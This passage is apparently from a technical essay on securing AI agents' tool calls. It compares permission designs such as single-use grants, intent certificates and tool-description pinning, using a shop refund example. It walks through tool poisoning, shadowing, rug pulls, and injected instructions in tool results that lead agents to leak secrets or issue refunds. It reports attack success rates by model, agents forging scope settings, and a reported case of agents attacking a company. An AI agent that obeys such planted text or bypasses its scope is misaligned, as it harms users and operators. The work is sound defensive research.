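where ≺ means "happens before". *Issued* means that a trusted authority signed a grant for this proposal, and *Exact* means that the request and its caller match the grant. The claim, authorization and dispatch must all belong to the same attempt. This holds even if an attacker controls everything the agent sends, provided that the issuer, the database and the gateway are sound and no other route leads to the target. It doesn't establish that the target carried out the request, or that the request was a good idea.

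### A changed target and a substituted adapter description

In an example from He and Yu, an agent has approval to drain a test node (take one machine in a cluster out of service). The agent presents the valid grant but names a production database node as the target. The gateway finds the mismatch and refuses the request before it claims the allowance, so the grant still works for the test node. Similarly, a grant for a 40-euro refund on order A-1042 wouldn't work for another order or amount.

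The grant also contains a hash of the adapter's description. This description defines the format of each action, how to identify the resource, and what the adapter can guarantee, such as whether the target checks a condition and makes the change in a single step. If someone substitutes a description after admission, for example one in which the amount is in euros instead of cents, the hash no longer matches and the gateway refuses the request.

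The hash covers only the description, so it wouldn't have detected postmark-mcp's hidden recipient.

### What counts as using a permission twice

Two gateways may receive the same grant at the same moment. If each checked the allowance first and marked it as claimed later, both could find it unclaimed. KedgeFlow therefore checks and marks the allowance in one atomic transaction, which either happens completely or not at all. The database orders these transactions, so the first changes the allowance from unclaimed to claimed, and the next fails because the allowance is already claimed.

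Replacing a grant doesn't create another allowance, because the new grant uses the same allowance as the old one, and the authority can replace a grant only before somebody claims it. The proof also assumes that the database never returns to an earlier state. If an operator restored a backup from before the claim, a used grant could work again until it expired.

Faramesh prevents repeats by marking the hash of the action as used, but this can also block legitimate requests. Suppose order A-1042 contained two kettles at 40 euros each, and the customer reports them broken on different days. The second refund has the same order number, amount and currency as the first, so Faramesh would treat it as a repeat. The policy can allow an action to repeat, but then this check no longer stops accidental repeats.

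In KedgeFlow, the second kettle would get its own allowance. But if admission approved the same refund twice by mistake, the gateway would accept both grants, since it doesn't compare requests across allowances. KedgeFlow relies on admission to prevent this. Both designs would work better here if each refund included a complaint number. The number would have to come from a trusted complaints database, because an agent that chose it could make an old refund look new.

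### Why a lost response doesn't permit a retry

If the payment service's confirmation gets lost, KedgeFlow records the outcome as unknown and keeps the allowance marked as used. The gateway then refuses the same grant, even with a new request number, because the first request may have succeeded or still be on its way.

The control plane can query the payment service for the outcome. The answer must match the original attempt, allowance and grant, and include the payment service's own reference, because an employee may have made a 40-euro refund on the same order. If the query finds no refund, the first request may still arrive later. He and Yu therefore require reliable evidence that the first request had no effect, protection against a late effect, and a fresh admission before anyone tries again. One such protection is a fence, a sequence number that lets the target reject requests older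 than the latest one it has received.

This caution can leave the outcome unknown indefinitely if the payment service offers no way to look up an attempt, and the customer may have to wait for a person to investigate. Unknown outcomes are easier to resolve when the payment service accepts idempotency keys, but KedgeFlow doesn't assume that every target accepts them.

The reference implementation doesn't yet handle a gateway crash between the claim and the recorded outcome, which leaves the allowance used without an outcome that the recovery code can process. From reading the code, He and Yu identify five points where a crash could cause problems like this, but they didn't test any of them by crashing the system.

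Faramesh's treatment of lost responses is less clear. Fatmi requires a new decision for each retry because the policy or state may have changed, but a new decision doesn't establish whether the first refund went through. Whether Faramesh blocks a second payment depends on when it marks the hash as used, and the paper defines this mark in two ways. In one passage, it means that a final decision exists. Read literally, this would mark the hash as used as soon as an action was permitted, so no permitted action could ever run. In another passage, it means that the action has been executed, but after a lost response the control plane has no way to confirm that.

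### Faramesh's zero bypasses and its coverage of 0.9993

Fatmi tested Faramesh on one Apple M1 workstation, with generated requests and an executor built for the tests. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds. None of 10,000 direct calls without a permit succeeded, and neither did any of 10,000 calls through a different software library. The executor also refused 50,000 requests made under an outdated policy. When 64 concurrent workers sent a million duplicates of one request, it never ran more than once.

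The paper also reports a "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation and 0.9987 with bypass attempts. It defines this as

Coverage = 1 − (executions without a valid permit ÷ all execution attempts).

By this definition, a coverage of 0.9993 means that seven in every 10,000 attempts ended in an execution without a valid permit. Coverage would have been exactly 1 if the executor had refused every request without a permit. If both the coverage figure and the count of zero successful direct calls are correct, some other kind of request must have got through.

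Fatmi says that injected faults and deliberately malformed requests caused the gap in normal operation, and that direct calls that never received a permit explain the figure with bypass attempts. The formula shouldn't have counted these requests if the executor refused them. If the executor carried them out, malformed requests got past a check meant to stop them, and the claim that no action can bypass the control plane is false.

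The most likely explanation is that the test program counted refused attempts as executions. But this explanation doesn't fit the numbers well either, unless the coverage figure came from a much larger run. 10,000 refused direct calls would account for a gap of 0.13 percent only in a run of about 7.7 million attempts, and all the bypass tests in the paper add up to about 1.1 million.

Later in the paper, coverage instead means the share of actions with outside effects that the control plane evaluated first. This doesn't resolve the problem, because refused requests have no outside effects and so can't lower the figure. It would also count an action as covered if the control plane denied it and the executor ran it anyway. The number of changes at the target without a matching permit would be a more useful result.

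The test executor always checked for permits, so the tests also leave open whether an agent on an ordinary workstation could reach a service by another route. Faramesh rates its protection as "STRONG" only on Linux with root (full administrator) access. It rates its protection on macOS, the system used in the tests, as "PARTIAL".

### What KedgeFlow's tests covered

To test whether each allowance could be used only once, He and Yu had 32 or 128 clients compete for each of 1, 8 or 32 allowances. Across all the tests, clients made 6,560 attempts to claim 82 allowances. Exactly one attempt succeeded for each allowance, and the database refused the other 6,478.

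That is good evidence that the transaction works when many clients compete. The database, etcd, normally keeps copies on several machines so that it can survive the loss of one, but here all three members ran on one Mac. The researchers didn't test crashes, the loss of a majority of members or a restored backup. The clients sent their claims directly to the database, so the test didn't change anything at a target.

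Twelve other scenarios tested the gateway with a mock target, a program that stood in for a real cluster. The table shows eight of them.

| Scenario | Grants issued | Successful claims | Changes at the mock target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged approval in a tool response | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Different target after admission | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Different arguments after admission | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grant issued for another gateway | 1 | 0 | 0 |
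| 32 simultaneous calls with one grant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lost response followed by a second call | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful action under a permissive policy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three direct calls to the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the permissive-policy scenario, the request was to drain a node that should have stayed in service. The policy allowed it, so the request got a valid grant, passed every check, and the mock target made the change. Exact permission ensures that the system carries out what somebody approved, but it can't correct a bad approval. If the shop's policy had no upper limit on refunds, KedgeFlow would enforce a grant for a 4,000-euro refund.

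Two reasonable approvals can also be harmful together. He and Yu describe a three-node service that needs two nodes running. Two agents each get approval to drain a different node while all three are healthy. Both grants are valid and each agent uses its own only once, but only one node is left running. Preventing this would require the agents to reserve shared capacity, which the current version of KedgeFlow doesn't support.

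The three direct calls failed because the callers lacked either the required certificate or the credential that the broker supplies. The test code itself knew that credential, so the failures don't show that an agent on the same machine couldn't have found it. A script sent the malicious requests in place of a language model, which is fair because the design already assumes that an attacker controls the agent. A short test function made the admission decisions, which is a bigger limitation because in a real company the quality of those decisions would determine which harmful requests get a grant.

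The designers of both systems ran their own tests. He and Yu published their code and logs and list what they didn't test, which makes it easier for others to check the results.

### What each design trusts

Fatmi's trusted computing base consists of the program that produces canonical forms, the decision engine and the log, but not the tools. The design also assumes that the executor, which carries out actions, follows the decisions. The paper excludes executors that don't, as well as tools' hidden side effects. Since an executor that doesn't follow the decisions breaks the guarantee, the executor belongs in the trusted computing base too.

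Under Faramesh, an adapter like postmark-mcp could present a valid permit for an email to one customer and still add a hidden recipient. The Faramesh paper states that when the system runs in front of an MCP server, it checks tool calls and passes other messages on unchanged. Poisoned tool descriptions could therefore also get through.

He and Yu state that KedgeFlow's guarantees depend on the policy's administrators, the issuers' signing keys, admission, the shared database and the target's own checks, as well as on the gateway and the credential broker. The gateway verifies the issuer's signature but doesn't repeat the admission decision, so an attacker with the signing key could approve anything.

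The adapter and the gateway are both inside KedgeFlow's privileged boundary, and the adapter may use the target's credentials. The proof assumes that the adapter translates each approved action into a fixed call. A compromised refund adapter could send the payment service a request for 4,000 euros after the gateway had correctly verified and claimed a grant for 40.

KedgeFlow's adapter sends the target a hash of the grant with each request, but the payment service can't use the hash to check the amount without the grant itself. If it received the whole grant, it could compare it with the refund and refuse the 4,000 euros. But few payment services are likely to add a check for one customer's control plane. The shop could instead put the check in a proxy that holds the payment credential, like the one suggested for Postmark.

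## How attacks by outsiders, adapters and agents differ

KedgeFlow would stop an agent from changing an approved refund of 40 euros to 4,000, but it wouldn't stop the refund adapter from doing so, because KedgeFlow's proof assumes that the adapter is honest. The same theft therefore needs different defences depending on who commits it. The table compares the starting positions of the three attackers.

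| | Outsider | Compromised adapter | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting access | The gateway's address, or a web page or link that leads to it | A place behind the gateway, where approved requests arrive | The gateway, as a registered client |
| Credentials held | None, until it steals one | The target service's credential and any tokens clients send | Its own valid token |
| Form of the request | Often malformed, or crafted to get past a weak check | An ordinary call to the target, or a false tool result | Well formed, with permitted values |
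| What the control plane's log shows | A refusal, or a request in the name of a stolen token's owner | A permitted request and a successful result | A permitted request, recorded accurately |
| Checks that can stop it | Strict parsing, authentication, origin checks | Limits on its credential, or a separate proxy that holds the credential | Limits on amounts, comparison with what the customer asked for, human review |

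An attacker can move from one category to another. An outsider who steals the support agent's token looks like the agent from then on, and one who takes over a publisher's account can compromise an honest adapter. Some outside attacks leave nothing in the log of tool requests, such as the n8n attack, which went through a web form.

The agent's column is the same whatever caused the request, and the cause need not involve an outsider. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its own agents had likely attacked the AI company Hugging Face that July.

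### One refund attacked from three sides

Suppose a stranger without a token sends the shop's gateway a refund request for order A-1042 with two amounts, 40 and 4,000. The gateway refuses it for the missing token if it authenticates first, or for the duplicate field if it validates first. Either way, the request never reaches the adapter. The gateway should log the refusal, since Zhu and colleagues require gateways to record denied requests as well as permitted ones.

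The stranger would pass authentication with a stolen token, and only strict parsing would stop the duplicate field. Without strict parsing, the log could show 40 euros while the adapter paid 4,000.

In the adapter's attack, the support agent sends an ordinary request to refund 40 euros. The format is correct, the token is valid, and the amount is under the agent's limit of 100 euros. If the shop uses KedgeFlow, the grant matches too. The adapter then sends the payment service a request to refund 4,000 euros and returns a result showing a refund of 40. The gateway can check that the result has the right format and repeats the approved amount. The false result passes both checks, and nobody complains about the excess refund if the customer is working with the attacker.

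Some payment services reject a refund larger than the original payment. The adapter could get around this limit with many small refunds on other orders. A cap on how much the payment credential can refund would reduce the damage, and a proxy that checks outgoing calls could prevent it. Without these controls, the shop can only discover the theft afterwards.

The control plane's log can't reveal that the adapter's result is false, because everything in it about the payment came from the adapter. Chaining the log entries with hashes proves that nobody has changed them since the gateway wrote them, and a signature on the tool result proves that the adapter sent it, but neither proves that the result is true. If the control plane asks the adapter to look up the refund, the answer comes from the same source.

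The payment service moved the money, so its record contains the real amount. The shop has to fetch that record without going through the adapter, using a separate read-only credential. It needs the full list of refunds, because the adapter could have paid the approved 40 euros correctly and then made a second refund of 3,960. The shop must check that the approved refund is on the list and match every refund to a single permission with the same order, amount and currency.

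A receipt signed by the payment service would stop the adapter from inventing an amount. But if the adapter delivers the receipts, it can forward the genuine receipt for 40 euros and withhold the other.

An experiment on hostile tool servers shows why a second record is useful. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, set up a web server to stand in for the attacker's and logged every request it received. Of 2,113 successful attacks, 13 appeared only in that server's log. They also needed the malicious tool server's log, because some agent frameworks had obscured the tool names in their transcripts.

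The receiving server's log was also incomplete, because in 1,067 of the attacks the agent called a tool on the malicious server itself and nothing reached the receiving server. Similarly, the payment service's record would show a false refund, but not an adapter that copied customers' addresses and sent them elsewhere.

Finally, suppose the customer asks only when the kettle will arrive, and the support agent refunds 40 euros anyway. The agent's request is valid, the adapter pays exactly 40 euros, and the payment service's record matches the shop's log, so comparing records finds nothing wrong. To catch the problem, a person or a program has to notice that the customer never asked for a refund.

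### Comparing a request with what the user wanted

A person reviewing the draft could catch the unwanted refund, and so could a rule that every refund needs an open complaint. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, propose a more general check. Their gateway uses the user's message to create a short-lived certificate that lists the kinds of action the message justifies and the limits on them. The certificate can only narrow the agent's existing permissions. A question about a delivery would justify reading the order but not refunding it, so the gateway would hide `refund_order` from the agent and refuse a direct call to it.

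In one example, a user asks for a new entry with an amount of 23.50. The certificate covers that amount with a small margin, so a request for 2350 fails. The gateway derives certificates only from the user's authenticated message, so text in an attachment or a tool result can't add permissions.

Zhu and Wang tested the full system in 306 trials with real models on made-up tasks, and it executed no unsafe actions. It did accept some unsafe authority, which scored between 0.09 and 0.27 on their measure, but only in drafts that it hadn't executed. They could eliminate this, but the system would then do much less useful work, so the drafts still need careful human review.

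The method also fits the shop imperfectly because it assumes that the user's message is the right source of authority, but the shop's messages come from customers. If a customer asks for a refund by falsely reporting a broken kettle, the certificate would allow the refund because the customer asked for it.

Sometimes each request is acceptable and only the sequence is wrong. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant asked to find free times in a user's calendar. The assistant then searches the user's email and messages a colleague. It has general permission to use all these tools, but the user limited this task to the calendar. The paper's check starts from the permissions for the task and refuses any later step that exceeds them.

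On 1,248 test workflows, the check blocked all 1,008 that it should have, while the strongest alternative missed 509 of them. The researchers built the tests around the same kinds of violation that their rules cover, so a perfect score is not very surprising. Plans written separately by language models are a better guide to how the check might perform in use. On those, it caught 92.8% of violations and the alternative caught 68.8%.

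### When an adapter attacks through the agent

An adapter can also get the agent to make the harmful request. Suppose an attacker has compromised the shop's parcel-tracking adapter, which has no access to the payment service. A customer asks about a delivery, and the adapter returns a tracking result containing an instruction to refund 40 euros before replying to the customer. The agent sends a valid refund request, and the uncompromised refund adapter issues the refund.

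The log shows that the support agent requested a parcel lookup and then a refund, both with its own token. An investigator could easily conclude that the agent made a mistake. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a single trace that links the user's request, the model calls, the tool calls, any approval and the resulting change. To find the cause here, an investigator would also need the trace to include the exact text the model read. Tallam cites an old security principle that a system that can't prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably.

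This attack gives the adapter less power than a payment credential would. The adapter can get only what the agent can request, so the 100-euro limit and the human review of drafts still apply. The defences against a hostile agent also work against this adapter.

The misleading text can also be in the tool's description, an attack that Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named tool poisoning. The company's researchers connected the code editor Cursor to a tool described as adding two numbers. The description also contained instructions for the model to read a private login key and a file that often contains credentials for other adapters, and to pass both along in an extra argument. Cursor's approval dialog didn't show the full arguments, so the user couldn't see the key when asked to approve the call.

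In a second experiment, the adding tool's description contained a false claim that a separate, trusted email tool had to send every message to an address that belonged to the attacker. Cursor's agent then sent the emails there, even when the user had named another recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The agent never has to call the malicious tool, so a log of tool calls would include only the trusted one.

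Reviewing each of the shop's adapters separately isn't enough, because the description of a harmless-looking parcel tool can change how the agent uses the refund tool. Giving the parcel adapter to a separate agent that can't issue refunds would prevent that, as long as the two agents don't pass free text to each other.

### Descriptions that change after approval

A company may approve a harmless tool description and later receive a malicious one from the same adapter. Security researchers call this a rug pull. Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario in which a tool's new description includes a request for extra financial data, supposedly required to detect fraud. The control plane accepts the update without another approval. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent collects financial records and sends them to the tool.

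The usual defence is to pin each tool's definition, which means refusing the tool if its definition no longer matches the hash stored at approval. The hash should cover the tool's name, description, input schema and annotations, since the model may read all of them. Invariant Labs built this comparison into its scanner, MCP-Scan. Pinning would also have caught the WhatsApp attack in the NSA's guidance.

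Check Point Research found a related flaw in Cursor in July 2025. Once a user had approved an adapter's configuration, somebody could replace the command in it and Cursor would run the new command without asking. According to The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), version 1.3 asks for approval whenever an entry in the configuration file changes. This protects the command that starts the adapter, but not the descriptions the adapter sends after it has started.

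The maintainers of an MCP SDK rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's report about changing descriptions, replying that the protection was "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". A malicious adapter can indeed change its tools without announcing it, but the control plane can compare hashes without an announcement. Reviewing the calls instead leaves detection to a person who may see only a normal email or refund.

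None of the frameworks in the study compared a tool's description with an earlier version, and each requested the list of tools at most once per session. A hash of the description kept only for the current session would therefore detect no changes, so the control plane has to store the hash permanently.

Pinning a definition, like pinning a package's version, doesn't help if the approved one was already malicious. Even an honest developer's spelling correction triggers a new review, and reviewers who see many trivial changes may start approving them without reading them. An adapter can also do harm without changing its definition, as postmark-mcp did.

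Shaikh and Montaruli also tested a scanner that checked tool descriptions at registration for suspicious wording, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks and flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine just contained instructions to use another tool instead. The attacks it missed included instructions in another language and text phrased as a company policy. A scanner may still be useful for choosing which descriptions a person reads first, but it is too weak to approve tools on its own.

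### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

The first large test was *MCPTox*, from August 2025. It took 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers and used language models to write poisoned tools to go with them. It gave each agent the real tools, one poisoned tool and a harmless request, then recorded the calls the agent tried to make.

The test used three kinds of attack:

- **Explicit hijacking.** The user asks for something the poisoned tool claims to do, such as telling the time, and its description sends the agent to read a private file.
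- **Implicit hijacking.** The poisoned tool poses as a background check that must happen before some other action, so the user never asks for it.
- **Parameter tampering.** The description makes the agent use the right tool with a changed value, such as a different email recipient.

Parameter tampering worked best, with an average success rate of 46.7%, compared with 36.7% for explicit hijacking and 26.7% for implicit hijacking. It is also the hardest to notice, because the agent still calls the tool the user expected. In the shop, the agent would refund the right customer the wrong amount.

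Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest success rate, 72.8%. Models almost never refused, and the highest refusal rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, was under 3%. Better reasoning often raised the success rate. For example, turning on reasoning mode in the small model Qwen3-8b raised it from 14.0% to 41.8%.

The paper reports 1,348 test cases, although the counts for the three attacks add up to 1,497. A more important problem for judging adapters is that *MCPTox* counted an attack as a failure if the agent called the poisoned tool itself, because the researchers were studying stealthy attacks that use trusted tools. These calls made up 18.9% of the failures. A compromised adapter could have benefited from them, since a call gives it whatever data the agent includes.

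Shaikh and Montaruli ran a newer test from 22 to 24 July 2026, with 18 models, 11 agent frameworks and a baseline without a framework. They executed the tool calls instead of only recording what the model proposed. Each agent could access a planted secret, five ordinary tools and a malicious MCP server. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of runs that produced a verdict, and a repeat of the whole test gave almost the same overall rate.

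That figure combines outcomes, some much more serious than others. In 255 cases, about 2.8% of the scored runs, the secret was confirmed to have reached the attacker's web server. In 290 others, the agent only read the planted file. Many agents sent their calls to the malicious tool server, which recorded them without forwarding anything, so the true rate of harmful disclosure is probably between 2.8% and 22.9%.

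The choice of model mattered most:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Fable 5's figure excludes runs that the provider's content filter stopped. Counting all of its failed runs as successful attacks would raise the figure to 13.5%, but that seems too harsh because a blocked run doesn't leak anything.

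Nine of the 12 configurations had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the 12 checked tool descriptions for malicious instructions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, mainly because it doesn't allow two tools to have the same name. Of the 45 attacks, 14 copied the name of a legitimate tool. A gateway could easily adopt the same rule.

The two studies used different attacks and counted success differently, so their average success rates, 36.5% in the earlier study and 22.9% in the newer one, don't show a decline. But the newer results overturn the earlier finding that models hardly ever refuse, since Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times in 530 runs. More capable models are also no longer reliably at greater risk. Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks far better than its older ones, although Mistral's larger models did worse than its smaller ones.

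*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) found a similar but smaller improvement for tools that web pages offer to agents. Three of the attacks that relied on a tool's description succeeded, on average, 13 to 18 percentage points less often against a newer group of models than against an older one. Two attacks that exploited how pages register tools still worked 94% and 100% of the time on the newer models. These attacks make the registration system present the wrong tool, which a better model can't correct even if it learns to distrust descriptions.

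Even a rate of 0.4% does not guarantee security. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the attack as a prompt injection and then carried it out anyway. The attacks used published techniques, which the models may have seen in training. An attacker who can try many descriptions against one model would probably succeed more often than a fixed list of 45.

### What each design assumes about the adapter

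Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. Microsoft replied that the attacker would already have to control the MCP server, which its documentation for the agent framework AutoGen treats as trusted. Many research designs also treat adapters as trusted, even when they assume the agent is hostile.

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can choose every tool the agent calls and every argument. The attacker also holds a valid credential with limited access and can send any HTTP request, including ones with forged headers, but can't run code on the tool server or change its source code.

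Their design addresses a common way to separate tenants. Suppose one company owns several online shops, and its agent has access to all of them. The agent names a shop in each request, and the server checks that the agent may use it. If injected text makes the agent ask for a different shop's orders, the check passes. For a caller *p*, the data at risk is

Reachable(*p*) = ⋃ Rows(*t*) for all *t* ∈ *E*(*p*),

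where *E*(*p*) is the set of tenants that *p* may access and Rows(*t*) is the data of tenant *t*. One successful injection can therefore reach every shop the agent may use.

Baig and colleagues take the tenant from a signed credential instead of the tool's arguments. They tested this in 373 trials. When the tenant was an argument and models had a plausible pretext, they requested data outside their task in 26 of 41 trials, and the server returned it every time. Once the argument was removed, models could not request such data through the tools. However, in 12 of 56 trials, agents bypassed the tools by forging a setting that determined their scope, so the agent must not be able to rewrite the credential.

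This is a strong defence against the agent, but it does little against a compromised tool server, which can query the database for any tenant its own account can read. The stronger version of the design enforces the restriction in the database. But if the server sets the tenant for each connection, a compromised server can set a different one. To prevent this, the database would have to check the signed credential itself.

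*Containing the Autonomous Operator* assumes a stronger attacker. Its threat model includes a malicious or compromised tool server that can change its descriptions and responses at any time. The paper still assumes that the gateway, the policy engines, the identity provider and Kubernetes can be trusted.

Because of this, some of its rules are in the Kubernetes API server, which receives every change to the cluster. The sample rules, such as a ban on agents deleting services, still apply if someone bypasses the gateway with a stolen token. They could also restrict a compromised tool server, but as written they cover only accounts in a namespace (a named section of the cluster) called `agents`. The tool servers have the credentials for changing the cluster, so an operator has to make sure the rules cover their accounts too. The paper reports no measurements, so nobody has yet shown how well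 the combination works.

Zhu and Wang's list of attackers includes an "adapter attacker", who exploits a difference between what a tool declares and what it does, but their list of exclusions includes "dishonest domain adapters". They probably mean to include someone who exploits an unintentionally inaccurate declaration, such as that of a refund tool that also cancels a subscription, but to exclude adapters whose declarations are deliberately false. They also assume that adapters never understate their effects.

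A dishonest adapter could also mislead the human reviewer. Their design runs on top of OpenPort, which can request an estimate from an adapter of what a proposed action will affect. The reviewer may approve a draft based on that estimate. Zhu and colleagues bind the approval to a hash of the estimate so that nobody can change it later, but the hash would also protect a false estimate.

Zhang and colleagues usefully guard against false results by not accepting a tool's own account of what it did as evidence for later permissions. But they trust the list that defines each tool's actions, and they exclude hidden effects outside the path they monitor, as the 4,000-euro refund would be.

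### Which guarantees still hold against a hostile adapter

A guarantee against a hostile agent usually limits which requests can reach the adapter. Schemas, scopes, intent certificates and single-use grants could all work perfectly while a compromised refund adapter sends money without receiving a request.

Such guarantees do carry over when the adapter has to act through the agent, as the parcel adapter did. They also carry over when the target service enforces them, because the adapter's calls have to pass the same check as any other caller's. A rule in the Kubernetes API server or a limit on the payment credential can work this way.

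An operator can test a design by assuming that the adapter ignores every approval and can return false answers, then checking what still limits the damage. For the shop, a limit of 100 euros per refund is not enough, because the adapter could make 40 refunds of 100 euros instead of one of 4,000. The credential also needs a daily limit, and the shop has to check the payment service's record before the next day's allowance begins.
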